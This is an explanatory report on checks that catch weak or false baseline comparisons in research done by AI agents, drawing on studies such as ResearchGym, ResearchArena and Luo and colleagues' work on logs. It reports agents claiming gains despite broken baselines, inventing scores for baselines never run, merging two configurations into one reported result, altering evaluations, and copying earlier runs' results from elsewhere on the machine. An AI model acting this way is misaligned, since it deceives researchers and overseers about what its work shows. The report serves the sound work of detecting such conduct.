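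An agent that reviews its own work has a problem much like the shortage of good reviewers. Many published papers have weak baselines, so Fei and colleagues are too generous to people when they write that a human researcher who finds a broken baseline has to fix it before publication. Human papers rarely show whether the researchers noticed the problem, whereas agents often write it down. There is therefore no human figure to compare with the 82.5%, and it doesn't show that people are better at acting on the flaws they find.

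## Checks that expose or prevent a weak comparison

Agents often report a gain even after noticing that the baseline is broken, so the more promising checks don't rely on the agent's own review. Someone else can build a baseline afterwards, supply one beforehand, read the agent's files or set rules that the harness enforces.

### Baselines built by a language model

A reviewer who suspects that a simple method would do as well as a complicated one has to build the simple method to find out, and few reviewers have time. Ellington and colleagues had a language model do this work and measured the result with a ratio they call simple baseline strength:

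simple baseline strength = (automatic baseline − trivial predictor) / (deep-learning method − trivial predictor)

Each term is a score on the same test set. Suppose a published network scores 0.90, the automatic baseline 0.88 and the trivial predictor 0.50. The strength is (0.88 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.95, so the automatic baseline achieves 95% of the network's improvement over the trivial predictor. This calculation is the same as the share of expected performance in the sanity tests, with the published network's score as the target. It also works for error measures, where lower is better, because both differences change sign and the ratio stays positive.

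The 36 prediction tasks came from papers published between 2024 and 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They include predicting how well a substance dissolves, where a protein binds a drug and, from recordings of nerve signals, how hard a finger presses. Claude Opus 5 made five independent attempts at each task. In each attempt it wrote one script and ran it once, for up to 30 minutes on four CPU cores, without a GPU, internet access or pretrained networks. The test answers stayed outside the agent's container until the attempt ended.

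The median strength across the tasks was 95.5%. The mean was much lower, at 85.7%, because six tasks had a strength below 50%. On 12 tasks, the median attempt matched or beat the published network.

The prompt specified "a reasonable baseline model" but didn't require a simple one, and time and hardware limits were the main constraint on complexity. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, so some baselines were presumably small neural networks. A baseline that matches the published score shows that the published method's extra complexity wasn't needed to reach it, but not that a linear model would have been enough.

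#### Reading the percentages

A strength of 95% can hide a large difference in accuracy. In the task of predicting the energies of carbon-chain molecules, the trivial predictor's error is 11.206 and the published network's is 0.254. A baseline with an error of 0.8 would have a strength of (11.206 − 0.8) / (11.206 − 0.254), or 95%. Its error would still be more than three times the network's, which might matter a great deal to a chemist.

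On other tasks, the ratio exaggerates small differences. For solubility, the trivial predictor's error is 1.1024 and the network's is 0.95, so close that a change of 0.01 in the baseline's error changes its strength by almost 7 percentage points. Readers therefore need the original scores alongside the ratio.

A low baseline strength is also harder to interpret than a high one. If the automatic baseline matches the network, a simpler method is enough for the task. If it falls well short, either the task needs deep learning or the agent built a poor baseline.

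In the main experiment on the finger-force task, the automatic baseline had a strength of 1.01. In a separate experiment, the agent got the full text of the paper but not the task description file, and the baseline's strength fell to 0.15. That file tells the agent to train a separate model for each person and direction of movement. The lack of that instruction probably made the network look indispensable when it wasn't.

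#### Limits of the evidence

In at least 23 of the 36 tasks, the files given to the agent stated the score it had to reach. The agent could learn from this how good a model it needed, but not the test answers. The separate experiment gives some idea of how much this mattered, because it withheld the task description and masked reported scores in the paper's text. Median strength across its nine tasks was 0.88 with the full paper and 0.82 with no paper. Four of the nine were also in the main experiment, and strength was about the same in both experiments on all of these except the finger-force task. The agent can evidently build good baselines without a stated target, but four tasks are too few to show that the target never helps.

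Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no score because the script crashed, nearly always from an ordinary bug such as an array of the wrong shape. Ellington and colleagues left these attempts out of the main figures. If they are counted as zero, the mean falls to 79.6% and the median stays at 95.5%. Every task had at least one attempt with a score, so a reviewer using this method could usually try again after a crash.

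The sample includes only open-access papers whose researchers had released their data, so one in three is not an estimate of how often simple methods match deep learning in the wider literature. Papers without public data might have stronger or weaker baselines, and outsiders can't check them this way.

Ellington and colleagues also compared the automatic baselines with the networks' published scores instead of rerunning the networks. Some networks might have scored higher with more tuning, while others may have been tuned far more than the agent could manage in half an hour. On one task, the published score was the best of 488 configurations.

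### What agents can do when asked

These results make it harder to blame weak comparisons on a lack of skill. An agent that can recover most of a published network's advantage in one short run should be able to add a persistence forecast to an energy experiment. Claude Opus 5 wasn't one of the eight models that Fei and colleagues audited, so some of the difference may come from it being a better model. But the two tasks also differ in ways that would affect any model.

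An agent that only builds a baseline has no new method to favour or spend time on. Ellington and colleagues also gave their agent prepared data, a working metric and, in most tasks, a target score. An agent with a new research question has to find or make all of these.

The obvious response is to divide the work between two agents. After the first agent finishes its experiment, a second could receive the training data and the metric and be told to build the best model it can within a small budget, without seeing the first agent's method or the test answers. The harness would then add the second agent's score to the results table and calculate the strength, using the new method's score in place of the deep-learning score.

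In the heating-and-cooling run, the winning additive model had an R-squared of about 0.44, and a persistence forecast, which repeats the last value, might have reached 0.6. The simple baseline strength would then be 0.6 / 0.44, or about 1.36, which would show that the persistence forecast beats the new model.

This check would take little compute. Five attempts use at most two and a half hours of script time on four CPU cores, and the second agent can choose among them without seeing the test answers. Choosing the attempt with the highest reported validation score gave a mean strength of 0.92. The median attempt averaged 0.88 and the best attempt 0.93, so this method achieved most of the possible improvement over the median.

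More time might also help. On nine tasks, mean strength was 0.88 after a single attempt and 0.96 after five hours of repeated revision. The difference was not statistically significant, and it may not come from the extra time alone, because only the agents in the longer runs could read the published scores.

A second agent wouldn't fix the baselines already in the table. In the building-energy run, it might have built another good tree ensemble, but this wouldn't have shown how well the LSTM forecasts when given past energy use. If both agents run on the same model, they may overlook the same simple methods. Ellington and colleagues tested their procedure only on papers written by humans and only on prediction tasks, so its effect on agents' reports is unknown.

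### Baselines supplied in advance

Researchers can also choose and score the baselines before the agent starts. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a benchmark built from five machine-learning papers that received distinctions at 2025 conferences. The researchers kept each paper's datasets, evaluation code and baselines, but removed its proposed method. They gave the agent a results table with the baselines' scores filled in and a blank row for its own method. To check the set-up, they put each removed method back and confirmed that it came close to its published scores.

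An agent running GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model calls per run. It beat the strongest supplied baseline on the task's main test in 1 of 15 runs.

Even that win was mixed. The task was to explain which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction, and two scores measured the quality of the explanations:

| Method | CPD(A) | CPD(Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest supplied baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 |
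| The paper's own method, hidden from the agent | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| The agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |

The agent was 31% ahead of the baseline on the first score and 8% behind on the second, and higher is better on both. The reported improvement of 11.5% matches the average of these two differences. The gain on the first score is real, but someone who cared about the second would keep the baseline.

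#### What this prevents

Supplying the baseline stops the agent from lowering the score it has to beat. On a task that required learning new image categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy, below the supplied baseline's 86.75%. If the agent had built the baseline itself and reached only 78%, it could have reported a gain of 2.4 points.

A shortfall of that size is plausible. In a further run on the same task, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the removed method's main idea, without code or settings. The agent understood the idea, but its version scored 78.52%, about 9.5 points below the original researchers' 88.01%. This was a single run under a time limit, and the method was not serving as a baseline. But an agent that rebuilds a competing method from its description could underrate it in the same way, which is a good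 reason to start from the original code.

#### What it leaves open

A supplied baseline can be weak if the researchers who ran it tuned it badly. ResearchGym takes its baseline scores from papers in which the researchers were proposing a rival method, so they had the conflict of interest that Dahl and colleagues describe. The agent's low success rate shows that the baselines were hard for this agent to beat, but not that they were strong.

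The tuning can still be one-sided. In each run, the agent made about eight attempts at the main test, while the baseline's score stayed fixed. A narrow win could therefore come from the extra attempts.

A fixed baseline also does not ensure that the agent uses it well during the experiment. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that agents often committed to a method without first reproducing the baseline. Agents also changed several things at once or altered the evaluation along the way, so they could not tell whether a new version was better than the last.

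Even with a sound baseline, a comparison is misleading if the result being compared with it is false. On an image-text matching task, Claude Code reported 79.0% for finding the right text and 79.26% for finding the right image, and presented both as results of one method. They came from two separate configurations, each of which scored only 0.1% in the other direction. The researchers found this when they verified the results, and they discarded them.

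They also built an inspection agent that reads the logs, version history and changed files after each run. It looks for signs of cheating, such as edits to the evaluation code or suspiciously perfect scores. The researchers refined it by testing it on cheats they had planted. The same records would show how often an agent ran each method, but they didn't design the inspection agent to look for weak comparisons.

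Preparing baselines this way takes a lot of human work. The researchers started with 1,387 papers, used a language model to narrow them to 90, and chose and prepared the final five by hand. This approach works for a benchmark or for a team that studies the same problem repeatedly, but for a new question, there may be no existing collection of competing methods.

Giving agents the baseline code may also make their methods less original. Within each task, the agents' methods were mostly variations on one approach, and Garikaparthi and colleagues think the baseline code often influenced that choice. To avoid this, a harness could run the baselines itself and show the agent only their scores, but the agent could not then build on the strongest existing method.

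### Reviewing the files as well as the paper

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, studied how much a reviewer misses by reading only the paper. They built a light harness, ResearchArena, in which three agents chose ideas, ran experiments and produced 117 papers, along with code and logs, in 13 areas of computer science.

The first reviewer was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript. It gave the papers by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an average of 5.45 out of 10. It also scored 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and their average was 5.42 after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate.

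This near-tie means little, because the reviewer scored accepted and rejected human-written papers almost the same. It gave the accepted papers 5.59 on average and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. In the human reviewers' scores for the same papers, the gap was 1.52 points.

The three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points and that of Codex, running GPT-5.4, by 0.42. Access to the files may explain much of the drop, but its effect can't be isolated because the reviewers and their instructions also changed. For example, the second group could give only even-numbered scores.

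The researchers' own inspection is better evidence. Two of them checked each paper against its files:

| Agent | Paper doesn't match the files | Plan not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 17.9% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 33.3% |

The right-hand column includes papers with missing ablations and papers whose plan named a baseline that never appeared in the code. Kimi Code also reported scores for baselines it had never run. These scores look like any others in the results table, so a reader could detect them only by checking the files. Zhang and colleagues don't count these baseline problems separately, and inventing a baseline's score is a different fault from running a baseline that scores too low.

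#### A more direct test of access

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs and code help in detecting flaws in AI-run research. They ran two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2, on an invented task about classifying strings of coloured shapes, then asked a language model whether each project contained a methodological flaw. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, about as often as a coin toss, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

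The four flaws in the study were choosing favourable benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics and picking which results to report after seeing test scores. Weak baselines weren't among them, and the researchers supplied the best existing score. The files should also help detect weak baselines, because they contain the inputs, the training curves and the number of trials, but how much they would help is unknown. They may not be needed to detect a missing simple baseline, since a reviewer who knows the field could spot that from the paper alone.

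A supplied baseline still needs this kind of review because both agents sometimes generated their own data, or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in the paper. The agent's score and the baseline's score then come from different data, so the difference between them has no clear meaning.

An accuracy of 74% is also too low for rejecting papers automatically. Suppose one paper in five has a certain flaw, and the auditor is right 74% of the time on both flawed and sound papers. Out of 100 papers, it would flag about 15 of the 20 flawed ones and about 21 of the 80 sound ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Newer models may do better, but at 74% accuracy an auditor is more useful for pointing a human reviewer to a particular line of code or log.

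Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for any research done by an AI system. This seems right for baselines in particular, because the logs also record the runs that the agent left out of its paper.

### Written instructions

An easier approach would be to tell agents to make fair comparisons, and ResearchArena comes close to testing this. Under its planning guidelines for machine learning, the agent should include at least two baselines, one simple and one strong or recent, and give every baseline the same compute and tuning. It should also avoid intentionally weak baselines and test simpler alternatives to deep learning. The guidelines for other fields have the same structure.

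All three agents nevertheless tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own related-work sections mentioned newer ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the agents without the guidelines, so the guidelines may have improved the comparisons somewhat, but the agents clearly didn't always follow them.

The guidelines also told agents to carry out every step of the plan and to leave a note explaining any step they had to skip. Between 18% and 33% of each agent's papers still departed from the plan. A harness could check for missing baselines without a language model by comparing the planned baselines with the folders that contain results.

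### Rules that a harness could enforce

Several checks are simple enough for the harness to run itself. The table gives the fault that each would target and the closest thing to a test on agents:

| Rule | Fault it targets | Closest test on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Count the training runs that each method gets | Untuned baseline | None |
| Block a report if the baseline fails a sanity test | Misconfigured baseline | In the Dreamer experiment, a separate agent rejected a bad baseline after the run |
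| List each model's inputs and show the differences | Strawman baseline | None |
| Require a results file for every row of the table | Baseline that never ran | ResearchArena's written guidelines, which the harness didn't enforce |
| Have a second agent build a simple baseline | Missing simple baseline | None; Ellington and colleagues used human papers |

None of these studies tested a harness that withholds the report until the comparison passes, so the rules are proposals, and how well they work would depend on their details.

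#### Counting trials

A harness that launches every training run can count the runs without relying on the agent's report. It would record each run's method, settings, data and running time, and add the number of trials to each row of the results table. In the decision-threshold run, the table would have shown 128 trials for one method and none for the other, which might have made readers doubt the gain.

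A stricter harness could reject the table until the baseline has had as many trials as the new method, or at least a minimum number. An agent could satisfy this rule with worthless trials, such as ten baseline runs with almost the same settings. The harness could prevent that by drawing the baseline's settings from a range fixed before the experiment, much as Dahl and colleagues fix the tuning rules in advance.

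The harness could also rerun the baseline with any general improvement that the agent finds while working on its own method. The usual working loop lacks this step. To limit the extra compute, the harness could wait until the end and include only the changes that the agent kept.

#### Blocking a failed baseline

For the sanity tests, the harness needs a trivial predictor's score and a published or typical score for the baseline method. The harness can calculate the trivial predictor's score from the training data. The agent would have to find the published or typical score and enter it, with its source, before running the baseline, so that it couldn't choose a convenient figure afterwards.

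The harness could then block any comparison in which the baseline reaches less than, say, 80% of the expected improvement over the trivial predictor. The LSTM in the heating-and-cooling run reached under 13%, so it would have failed. The harness should run this test before the agent starts on its new method.

The 80% threshold is arbitrary, so an agent whose baseline falls short of it on a new dataset should also be able to pass by matching the published score on the published dataset. If it can't do either, it could still submit its other findings without the comparison.

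Like the sanity tests, this rule would miss a baseline whose published score is poor. It could also miss one that lacks an important input if the published version lacked it too.

#### Keeping the records out of reach

Any of these rules fails if the agent can change the records. During early work on ResearchGym, Claude Code couldn't generate the data it needed, so it searched the computer for earlier runs and copied their results into its own workspace. Garikaparthi and colleagues fixed this by isolating the workspaces. The trial log and the baseline's scores also need to be stored where the agent can't edit them.

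### The REFORMS checklist

REFORMS is a reporting checklist by Kapoor and colleagues for researchers, referees and journals. 19 researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 items, which are in eight groups. One item covers how researchers tuned the hyperparameters of the models they report, and another covers why they chose their baselines. Researchers who fill in the checklist give the page or section of their paper that answers each item.

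It mainly covers science that uses machine learning to support a claim about the world, though Kapoor and colleagues say that parts of it could also help research on machine-learning methods. It would be a better fit for an agent's study of which patients recover than for an agent's paper on a new optimizer.

There is some evidence that checklists change what human researchers report. Kapoor and colleagues cite NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where the share of submitted papers that came with code and data rose from about half in 2018 to over 75% after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019. Other changes that year may have contributed to the rise. Releasing code also lets others check a baseline but doesn't make it stronger.

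Kapoor and colleagues published the checklist in 2023 and did not report testing it on agents. An agent can quickly write a plausible justification for almost any baseline, so the answers would be more useful if each one had to cite a file. The answer about tuning could link to the harness's count of trials, and the answer about baselines could link to the results file and the published score.

The most useful item for the building-energy run would have been a more basic one that asks for a detailed description of every model, including its inputs. A truthful answer would have shown that the LSTM was missing an input.
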